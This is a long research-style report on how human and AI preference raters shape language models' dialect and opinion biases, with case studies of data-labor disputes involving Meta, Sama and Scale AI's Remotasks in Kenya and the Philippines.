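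Their dialect test used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English playing a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word. The original Mistral model guessed correctly about 8% of the time with every group. After one form of supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Later preference training made much less difference.

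The models improved on every English dialect tested, but they improved most on American English. Fine-tuning may not have created this gap. A model that fails more than nine times in ten has little room to do worse with one dialect than another, so pre-training may already have favored American English in a way the test could not detect. Either way, most of the visible gap appeared before training used any preference data.

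To test opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. The original Llama 2 model agreed with Nigerians slightly more than with Americans, by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1. The other chat models moved in the same direction. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil did not change significantly relative to the United States.

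Only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preference data. The preference data for the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, came from GPT-4. So a model can move toward American opinion and away from Nigerian opinion without any new human ratings. Human raters may have had an indirect influence, because GPT-4 had learned from human feedback. A developer that uses GPT-4 as the judge inherits whatever mixture of raters, rules and texts OpenAI used, and a host country cannot change that mixture by withdrawing its workers from the developer's project.

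These country comparisons cover models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small, so they can't establish which countries' opinions today's leading systems resemble. The method also has critics, including Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in their 2025 paper "Randomness, not representation". Researchers disagree about how stable a model's answers are when the wording changes. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with different prompts and answer orders, but they left open whether multiple-choice answers predict what a chatbot writes in ordinary conversation.

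### Audits of reward models

Raters' choices affect the reward model before they affect the chatbot, so testing the reward model directly removes some of the other influences. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models, collecting most of the results in 2024. Elle gave each model a survey question with every possible answer in turn, then converted the rewards into percentages. An answer with reward r receives a share equal to e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the answers.

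Overall agreement with the participants in PRISM, the survey of people's conversations with chatbots, ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Agreement varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. Some of the variation between models may come from the way rewards are converted into shares for each answer. If four answers have rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, their shares all fall between 23% and 28%. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes the shares to 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% without changing the order. Two reward models could therefore rank every answer identically and still differ in how well they match a divided public.

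The seven reward models were more consistent in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on questions from Pew's American polls. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is nearly the opposite of the educated, wealthy profile of OpenAI's tuned models. The reward models had different developers and data, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do rule out a general rule that human feedback gives models the opinions of graduates. A model that gives every answer a similar percentage will also look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group hardly improved the match.

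A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely followed how favorably Americans rated foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries included in both. It gave low scores to many countries in central Africa and the Middle East. But the chatbot trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as the original Mistral model had, probably because such questions seldom came up during training and the reward model had little opportunity to change the answers.

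Reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement and freedom (which psychologists call agency), while Gemma-based models favored words about love and relationships (communion). On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

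To find out whether preference data had caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it levelled off without closing. In another series of training runs, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons. That number was not enough to remove most of the difference between a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, and the other two. Two reward models that another team had trained by a different method still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

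These are large numbers for a small contract but not for a large developer. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. If a country's raters supplied a tenth of a 100,000-comparison dataset, the base model and the other 90% of the comparisons would both limit their influence. Agency and communion aren't national opinions, though, and raters might need less data to change a model's answers about religion or politics than to change its general word preferences. The experiment does show that two developers could buy identical ratings from workers in Nairobi and end up with reward models that favor different values.

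### Poorer raters, richer opinions

Much rating work is done in poorer countries, yet the models in these studies often express opinions closest to those held in rich, English-speaking ones. This contrast is puzzling partly because it combines facts about different models.

| Models tested | Who supplied the preference judgments | Whose opinions the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tuned models | Not public; many InstructGPT raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi | Groups of Americans |
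| Anthropic's 2023 model | Mainly North Americans | People in many countries |
| Llama 2 Chat | People hired through vendors, in countries Meta did not name | People in seven countries |
| Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr | GPT-4 | People in seven countries |

None of the tests in these rows compares a model known to rely on raters in a poorer country with a survey of opinion in that country. The Anthropic model's raters were American, which is enough to explain its closeness to American opinion. It is harder to explain why models with GPT-4 as their rater also moved toward American opinion, and why Filipino and Bangladeshi raters left no obvious trace in OpenAI's models, if they in fact left none.

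Of the possible influences, pre-training text has the most direct support. English dominated the pre-training of the Anthropic model, and the reward model experiments show that a base model's values can persist through a large amount of preference training. But pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because the original Llama 2 and Mistral models agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans until later training reversed the order. Some of that later training imitated other chatbots, as the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2 and Starling included ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. One company's choices can therefore spread to models whose developers never hired its raters.

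Strict rater instructions would explain why ratings from Manila might produce a model with Californian views, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same raters different instructions and comparing the resulting models.

Selecting raters could have a similar effect even without instructions. Surveys measure the average opinion of a whole country, while vendors hire people who read English well and often have degrees. Suppose 70% of a country's adults consider something unacceptable, but only 40% of its young graduates do. If a vendor hires young graduates there, most of its raters will find it acceptable. A model trained on their ratings would then disagree with most of the country's adults, even though every rating came from that country. Researchers could check this by comparing models with educated English speakers in each country instead of with the national average. The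 overlap between OpenAI's raters and the groups its models matched fits this explanation, but it fits others too.

Anthropic trained its model partly on principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and on others drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the model's answers were still closest to Western opinion. Durmus and colleagues did not test a version trained without these principles, so their effect is unknown. The principles may also have affected the measurement. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 67.3% probability to "Depends on the situation", and its written answer declined to make a moral judgment. A rule against taking sides would produce that answer, but the survey method treats it as an opinion and matches it to the country with the most similar responses.

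### The "delve" hypothesis

A rare word should be easier to trace from raters to a model than an opinion that millions of people hold. In early 2024, readers noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more than most writers do. That April, Alex Hern suggested in a *Guardian* column on how cheap, outsourced labor in Africa was shaping AI English that the habit came from African raters. "Delve" was supposedly common in African business English, especially in Nigeria, so the raters had favored it and the model had learned to use it. If this is right, raters can pass a local habit into a product used worldwide without being asked to.

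The hypothesis requires that the word be more common in the raters' English than elsewhere, that the raters wrote it or preferred answers containing it, and that there were enough of these raters to affect the model. The evidence for the last condition is weak. Of the 19 people who answered the InstructGPT survey, one was Zimbabwean and none were Nigerian. Sama's workers in Kenya labeled harmful passages for OpenAI and did not choose between ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI may have used many more African raters later, but it has not published who its later raters were.

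Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested whether words that ChatGPT overuses are especially common in any one variety of English. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, where "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words that had become much more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused. They then compared how often these words appear in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries, and found no evidence that any one variety favored them.

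That result counts against the hypothesis, but only weakly for "delve". Most of the national samples contain only about a million words. At the 2020 rate in PubMed, all forms of "delve" would appear about once in such a sample. If Nigerian writers used the word five times as often, researchers would expect five cases instead of one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Testing 21 words together gives more information about overused words in general. Testing a claim about business English would require a much larger collection of business writing from Nigeria and elsewhere.

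Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters prefer such words. They recruited 201 people in India through Prolific and showed them pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had written for the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one without. Overall, participants had no statistically clear preference. When the first sentence contained "delve", about 58% chose the version without the overused words. Some of them may already have associated "delve" with ChatGPT, in which case their choices can't show how earlier raters would have reacted. Forcing the words into an abstract may also have made it worse. The experiment included no Africans, so it couldn't test Hern's explanation directly.

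Juzek and Ward's second experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), came closer. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same scientific abstracts. One version had only pre-training, and the other had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. The second used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the first. Juzek and Ward then weighted each word by how much its use had increased, generated many variants of each of 50 abstracts, and built 30 pairs in which one variant scored high on these words and the other low.

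The 400 recruits lived in poorer countries where English is an official or widely used language. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers kept 4,039 ratings from just over half the recruits. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

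Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant. Their main test treats each rating as independent, although each participant supplied about 19 of them. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests the result against zero when it should test against 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The experiment suggests a small preference, but the evidence is weaker than the paper presents it.

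A small preference could still matter, because training can amplify it. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a reference model that produces both versions equally often, a 52.4% win rate would lead the trained model to produce the favored version about 72% of the time. That is a large change, but much smaller than an 80-fold increase in a single word. "Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, went against the pattern, since participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. They may have recognized it as typical of AI, as the Indian participants may have recognized "delve".

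The experiment leaves the question about geography open because nobody showed the same pairs to Americans or Britons, who might have had the same preference. The researchers had also removed every text containing the 21 best-known overused words, so participants never saw "delve". Juzek and Ward list the raters' age, dialect, location and the task itself as possible causes. Hurried raters anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming fashionable before ChatGPT, and young people might favor such words. To detect a difference between 52.4% in one country and 50% in another with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each.

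*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a later study in which Juzek compared text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human writing in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the words that the model overused included a verb meaning something like "emphasize". Nigerian English can't have directly supplied the Finnish or Turkish verb, but if most of the training judgments were in English, the model might have carried an English habit into other languages by translation. The pattern therefore fits both a general preference for formal, emphatic prose and a local habit that spread from English, and it doesn't show in which country either began.

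## Kenya: court cases, a liability bill and a lost contract

Kenya has the most complete record of attempts to gain bargaining power over a foreign technology company. Since 2022, former content moderators have sued Meta and its vendor Sama in Nairobi, and Kenyan judges have ruled that Meta must answer the claims there. The government, meanwhile, has backed a bill meant to attract outsourcing firms. In 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies and later went into liquidation. The workers in these disputes mostly moderated social media posts or annotated images, video and speech, so their cases provide little evidence about preference data itself. They do provide evidence of how a foreign technology company responds to pressure from a host country.

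### The suits against Meta and Sama

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data and help train its AI systems, according to *Kenya: Meta closes East African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). Within two years, Sama's Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms, including beheadings and child abuse. Sama came to handle most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

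Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, filed the first suit on May 10, 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit* summarizes both sides' arguments. In the filings, Motaung accuses Sama of using misleading job titles such as "call centre agents" and of not warning applicants about what they would see. Motaung was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, tried to form a union, and lost the job. Sama says it dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues.

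Besides compensation, Motaung wants the suit to secure the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own staff, protection for union activity, and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. He is asking a judge to impose the sort of terms that a government or a union might seek in negotiations.

Meta replied that it had never employed Motaung and that a Kenyan court could not try a company that isn't registered in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers argued that Sama acted as Meta's agent, since Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to drop Meta from the case, and Meta appealed.

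By then a second dispute had begun. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and do only labeling, cutting about 200 jobs. Meta moved the moderation contract to Majorel, a Luxembourg company that also operated in Nairobi. Former Sama moderators applied to Majorel and heard nothing back. They sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in March, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them and that the redundancies were punishment for organizing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya: Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* counts 43 people in the original filing, while later reports give between 184 and 187 petitioners.

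The court suspended the dismissals on March 21, 2023, and ruled in April that it could hear the claims against Meta. Foxglove, a British organization that supports the moderators, reported that in an interim ruling on June 2, Judge Byram Ongaya found Facebook to be their "true employer". Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) describes the ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world. DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* gives two of the court's reasons: the moderators worked with Meta's own technology and had to meet its performance and accuracy targets. The court also ordered Meta to provide proper medical and psychological care.

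Ongaya described Sama as "merely an agent or manager". Sama disputed this and said Meta was simply its client, as Lokmat Times (2023) reported. Ongaya's finding was provisional because the trial had yet to take place. The two sides agreed to mediation in August 2023, but talks collapsed in October. An attempt to have Meta held in contempt of court failed in December.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases and upheld the lower-court rulings on jurisdiction, the Eastleigh Voice reported. The judges did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful, and TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024) quotes them as saying that this main dispute was still pending. The moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each if there were 185 of them. Some told the Associated Press that they had earned about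 $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. At that wage, $8.6 million is more than 1,700 years' pay, so the claim is a poor guide to what a court might award.

The appeal ruling came 28 months after Motaung sued and decided only where the case could be heard. Further rulings were due on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed them (Capital News, *Kenya: Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*, 2026). On April 22, nearly four years after the first filing, the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in the consolidated cases, but it had not yet issued a final judgment (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have since claimed 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn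 over trauma, exploitation claims*).

### Why an office in Nairobi mattered

Hosting the work also allowed people who had never worked for Sama to sue. Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, both Ethiopian, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, filed a petition against Meta on December 14, 2022. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead after a viral post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the region's main party. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service required such disputes to be heard in American courts.

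Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court disagreed and held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was operating a content review center in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Meta told the court that Sama stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the filing. If the petitioners had waited until that summer, they would have needed a different argument, perhaps based on Majorel's work in Nairobi.

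The court's reasoning makes hosting the work legally valuable to Kenya, but it also gives companies a reason to leave. Meta could not escape the existing petition by changing vendors, but a company with no moderation or annotation center in Kenya would be harder to sue there. A ruling against a company could therefore drive away some of the operations that Kenyan courts rely on for jurisdiction.

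A former Sama worker whom Tech Policy Press calls Grace said that Sama staff who worked on Meta's AI products used Meta's software, as the moderators had. A court that accepts Ongaya's reasoning about control might therefore treat Meta as the employer of its annotators too. The argument would be weaker for a rater who uses a vendor's own platform and whose work the vendor checks, even if the developer wrote the instructions.

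### Organized workers

Nairobi's moderators also organized. In May 2023, with support from the established Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first union for content moderators. The African Content Moderators Union later helped researchers identify vendors across the continent. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has organized annotators and raters.

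This organizing didn't stop Meta from switching vendors in 2023. Foxglove told TIME, in *Sama and Meta are co-defendants in a Kenyan lawsuit*, that workers had reported that Majorel's base pay was about half of Sama's. If so, moderators were competing with people in their own city who would accept less. A union covering a single vendor has little power in that position, but one covering several can make switching less useful to the client.

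Workers have also used European law. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator living in Nigeria, asked Sama and Meta for the personal data they held. European data protection law applied to Sama because it had an office in the Netherlands. Sama sent only part of the data, but Facebook's reply indicated that Sama had passed Malgwi's data to Meta, according to a Rest of World report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Such records could help show how closely a client was involved with workers it did not formally employ. However, Malgwi obtained them because Sama had an office in Europe, and a country could benefit from European law in the same way even if it hosted little data work.

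### Ruto's promise to outsourcing firms

In December 2024, about three months after the appeal ruling, President William Ruto promised that outsourcing firms would no longer face court cases like those against Sama. He also said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its legal troubles. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, lists Sama offices in both Kenya and Uganda, so a move was plausible. Ruto treated the possibility that Sama would leave as a reason to reassure employers, which showed other vendors that a threat to move could influence policy.

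The promise seems to refer to the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, had introduced it in November, but it did not have its first reading until March 18, 2025. Parliament enacted a separate National Assembly bill with the same name in December 2024. The outsourcing provisions that worried the moderators' supporters were in the Senate bill, which was not yet law.

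Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the Senate bill as introduced. The outsourcing rules are part of a wider package, much of which concerns investment promotion. The bill's stated purpose is a "conducive environment for doing business". It would set up a single center where investors could deal with taxes, permits and labor compliance, and entitle each holder of an investment certificate to 12 work permits for owners, managers and technical staff.

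### What the Senate bill would change

Clause 10 would change who counts as an employee or employer, and clause 11 would add a new section, 5A, on outsourcing companies. The table compares the bill with the definitions it would replace.

| Subject | Current Employment Act | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A person employed for wages or a salary, including an apprentice | Adds people who work remotely or on site in an outsourcing arrangement |
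| Employer | A person or organization with a contract of service to employ someone, including its agents and managers | Keeps this basis and covers remote and on-site work |
| Contract of service | May be oral or written, express or implied | No change |
| Outsourcing company | Covered by the general definition of employer | Must provide tools and answer employees' claims about their contracts |
| Foreign client | No separate definition | No immunity; appears only as a "third beneficiary" that may own the tools |

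Under section 5A, an employer that operates as an outsourcing company would be "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract of service. It could not defend itself by arguing that another company had benefited from the employee's work.

The bill makes the outsourcing company responsible, but not solely responsible, and it doesn't bar claims against the foreign client, so it shields the client less than critics say. An employee could still argue that the client had become an employer through an implied contract, with the outsourcing company acting as its agent. Ongaya's ruling described Sama as an agent or manager, and the bill would keep both words in the definition of employer.

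But the bill would help a client avoid liability. Suppose an outsourcing company in Nairobi employs a rater to compare chatbot answers for a developer in California and fails to pay $2,000 in overtime. Under section 5A, the outsourcing company is the obvious one to sue, and it cannot blame the developer. If the rater sues the developer as well, the developer's lawyers can argue that Parliament has already decided who must pay. A judge could reject that argument, since the bill doesn't say that only the outsourcing company is liable. The rater would still have to prove that the developer was an employer, probably by showing how closely it controlled the work.

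Supporters have a reasonable case for a clear local employer in this example. A rater can find and sue a company in Nairobi more easily than one in California, and many claims are about wages that the vendor should have paid. The bill would also explicitly extend workplace safety law to remote locations. Problems arise when the vendor can't pay or the client caused the harm. A vendor may have little control over the kinds of images its workers see or the targets they must meet.

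The bill also seems inconsistent with Ruto's promise. Section 5A would make outsourcing companies easier to sue over employment contracts, because it would remove one of their possible defenses. Any protection from claims would go to their clients. But the bill might have little effect on claims like Motaung's, which rely partly on constitutional rights to dignity, privacy and freedom of association. Section 5A covers claims about the contract of service, and the bill, according to its explanatory memorandum, does not limit fundamental rights. The bill also does not mention pending cases.

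It is less clear whether the new rules would protect online platform workers. The bill defines outsourcing as the transfer of an organization's recurring internal activities to another company under a contract, which could cover rating a chatbot's answers. But a company still counts as an employer only if it has a contract of service with the worker, and platforms often classify their workers as independent contractors. A rater might therefore have to prove that they are an employee before section 5A could protect them.

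The Senate passed the bill on August 7, 2025. In June 2026 a court dismissed a challenge to it as premature, so opponents could try again if it became law. In July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, where majority leader Kimani Ichung'wah defended clause 10 as a way to recognize remote workers and create jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). He said the existing law assumed a letter of appointment and a physical workplace. That overstates the problem, because the current definition of a contract of service already includes oral and implied agreements. A clearer rule could still save remote workers from having to litigate the point.

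### The smart glasses and the end of Meta's contract

After Sama gave up content moderation, it kept annotating data for Meta's AI products. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama's workers were reviewing private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Some of it showed people having sex (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026). On March 31 Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation that the office had opened on its own initiative (HapaKenya, 2026).

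Meta ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers' report. On April 16 Sama announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs. The companies and their critics give different reasons for the decision.

- **Meta** said that Sama did not meet its standards, according to the website AI Directory.
- **Sama** presented the loss as an ordinary change in a client's plans. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told TechCabal, in *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, that client programs evolve. Sama also said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work there, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported.
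- **Some observers in Kenya** suspected that Meta was retreating from scrutiny. HapaKenya reported this as speculation.

The timing makes a connection with the disclosures plausible but doesn't prove one. Meta's explanation and its critics' suspicions could both be true. If the standards concerned confidentiality, Meta might have seen the workers' conversations with journalists as a breach, while the workers saw them as a warning about users' privacy. Internal messages or the contract could show what Meta objected to and when it first considered leaving.

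A dispute in Spain makes it harder to treat the lost contract as a response to Kenya alone. In 2025 the Canadian company Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona after Meta ended a moderation contract there. More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A minority union, FIST, calls the redundancies retaliation and has asked a court to cancel them, although the main unions had agreed to the terms. Meta may have been punishing workers in both countries, or it may have been cutting outsourced work for reasons unrelated to their complaints. In either case, Spain's greater wealth and stronger labor institutions did not save the jobs.

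Most of the annotation work Sama lost was unlike rating chatbot answers. Owuor (2026), in *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract*, describes the company as a specialist in computer vision, which trains systems to interpret images and video. The 1,108 redundancies therefore do not measure how much preference data Kenya produced or lost.

### Sama's liquidation

On November 9, 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The source was a letter to the company's creditors. Lawsuits may well have contributed, since they cost money and can scare away customers. But Sama had also lost a major contract with Meta less than seven months earlier, and it had a reason to blame its opponents in court. The company's accounts would help separate the cost of the litigation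 from the loss of Meta's business.

The liquidation could make a victory worth much less to the people suing Sama. A liquidator divides whatever a company has left among its creditors, and there may not be enough for claimants who are still waiting for a judgment. This makes Meta's position as a defendant even more important, because Meta has ample money to pay the moderators if the final judgment holds it liable. They may collect little if only Sama is liable.

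The same problem would arise under section 5A of the Senate bill, which sends every contract claim to the outsourcing company and so protects workers only while that company can pay. Parliament could address this by making the client liable for unpaid awards, or by requiring outsourcing companies to carry insurance or post a bond, but the bill as introduced does none of these things.

Eight days after TIME's report, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, described new demands from the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa. It wants compensation for data workers, investigations into the companies, and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry. It argues that workers currently have to pursue a contractor rather than the company that benefits from their work. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of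 digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

### How much leverage did Kenya have?

Moderators in Kenya at one time handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, and Meta kept that work in Nairobi when it changed vendors in 2023. This suggests that Nairobi had some value to Meta beyond Meta's relationship with Sama. Some of that value came from moderators such as Motaung, whom Sama had brought in from other African countries, and a vendor might have been able to assemble the same language skills elsewhere. Video annotation depends less on local languages, and nothing in the public record shows that Meta needed Kenya in particular for it.

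Meta could also change suppliers quickly. In 2023, Sama's moderation work ended about two months after the company announced it would leave the field. In 2026, the contract ended even sooner after the glasses report. These dates show that Meta was willing to end large contracts within months, even while it was in court with the same vendor's former staff. They don't show how long Meta took to train replacements or whether quality suffered.

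A stoppage would hurt Kenya sooner. If the 1,108 workers earned the $414 a month that the moderators reported, their combined wages came to about $460,000 a month, or $5.5 million a year. That is a small sum for Meta and for Kenya's economy, but more than a thousand households had to replace that income. Migrant workers who lost their jobs could also lose the right to stay in Kenya. A long dispute would also hurt the government politically, because it had promoted outsourcing as a source of jobs.

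Kenya's greatest success was establishing in its courts that a foreign company could face trial over work a contractor did in Nairobi. The courts also issued interim orders and summoned witnesses. This gave workers power they would not have had if Meta had won its challenge to the courts' jurisdiction. But a court can award compensation for a lost job more easily than it can make a foreign client renew a contract. The March 2023 order suspended the dismissals, but Meta still moved the moderation work to Majorel.

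Much of the pressure on Meta came from workers and judges, who could act whether or not Kenya had a large share of the market. One moderator can bring a constitutional claim, and a few annotators can tell a journalist about private footage that matters to users worldwide. Such actions can cost a company money and damage its reputation, even if it can replace the workers. But the workers can lose their jobs as a result, and the government doesn't necessarily gain anything it can use to negotiate better terms.

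The government mostly used Kenya's position to try to attract investors. Gathimba argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs led it, in effect, to take Meta's side. Ruto's promise and the Senate bill fit that description better than the actions of the data protection commissioner, who opened an investigation, or the courts, which ruled against Meta. These institutions were not negotiating together. The president offered companies protection from lawsuits while judges were allowing the lawsuits to proceed, so a company could hope that politicians would remove a burden the courts had imposed.

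Kenya's experience is only a partial test of a host state's leverage, because the government never demanded higher wages, local training or a share of the profits in these disputes under threat of withholding the work. Meta's departure from Sama shows that such a threat would have been risky, but not that every version would have failed. A demand coordinated with other countries, or limited to work that needed Kenyan languages or knowledge, might have been harder for Meta to avoid.

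Preference data could be harder still for Kenya to use in this way. Meta's moderation needed a staffed center in Nairobi, which gave the courts a reason to hear the cases. A Kenyan who compares chatbot answers at home may work for a foreign platform with no office in the country, as people did for Scale AI's Remotasks before it withdrew from Kenya. To hold the developer responsible, the worker would have to persuade a court that directing the work over the internet was enough for it to hear the case.

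## The Philippines, Venezuela and India: national policy and bargaining positions

Kenyan judges could take jurisdiction over Meta because its moderators worked in a Nairobi office. In the Philippines, Venezuela and India, many data workers log on to a foreign platform from home or an internet café, often without a local employer. The three governments are otherwise in very different positions. The Philippines has a big outsourcing industry it does not want to put at risk, Venezuela became a source of cheap labor when its economy collapsed, and India has a market that AI developers want to sell to.

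### Remotasks in the Philippines

Filipinos were working on Remotasks, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, as early as 2017. By 2023, former employees put their number at 10,000 or more. For the Washington Post investigation *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former workers. All but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had finished. One worker spent four hours on a task priced at $2 and received 30 cents. Another expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. A third worker had earned more than $150 when the platform closed his account, and he never received it.

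Even if paid in full, a worker earning $2 for four hours would make only $4 in an eight-hour day, while the Philippine minimum wage was then between $6 and $10 a day, depending on the region. Remotasks treated its workers as freelancers, so it set its own rates. Its terms also let it withhold payment for work it judged inaccurate, and workers said a rejected task might earn as little as 2% of the original price.

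Scale AI replied that delays were "exceedingly rare" and that it had trained specialists to review pay disputes. The 36 interviews can't show how common the problem was, but the reporters also read an internal Remotasks messaging platform, where supervisors regularly announced late or missing payments, sometimes more than once a month on the same project. These messages are harder to dismiss because they came from the company's side.

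Much of the work was labeling images and video, for example to help self-driving cars tell pedestrians from palm trees. Some workers edited text for language models, which is closer to writing demonstrations than to comparing answers. The investigation is therefore better evidence of a platform's power over Filipino workers than of Filipino influence on a reward model.

Workers told the Post that they could at first earn as much as $200 a week. In 2021 the rate on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than 1 cent, according to a former employee of Scale AI's Philippine affiliate. Tan and Cabato link the fall to Remotasks' expansion to India and Venezuela at about that time, and the owner of a local outsourcing firm described a "race to the bottom".

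The dates don't quite fit that explanation. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that Scale AI entered Venezuela in 2019 and cut bonuses at the start of 2021, so pay was falling in both countries at about the same time. Scale AI may have been lowering its rates everywhere as its pool of workers grew, instead of simply moving tasks from Filipinos to cheaper Venezuelans. Filipino workers earned less either way, but if so, a government that wanted to stop the fall would have had to deal with a worldwide price.

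Workers also knew little about each other's treatment. Venezuelan and North African workers told MIT Technology Review that the Filipinos they spoke to had never experienced such mistreatment. A year later, Filipinos described very similar problems to the Post. People who think that workers elsewhere are doing better have less reason to organize with them.

### What Philippine officials did

Ivan John Uy, who headed the department that regulates the technology industry, told the Post that data annotation was an "informal sector" without protective rules. The department did not know how much the workers earned. Officials also said they worried about stifling a new industry.

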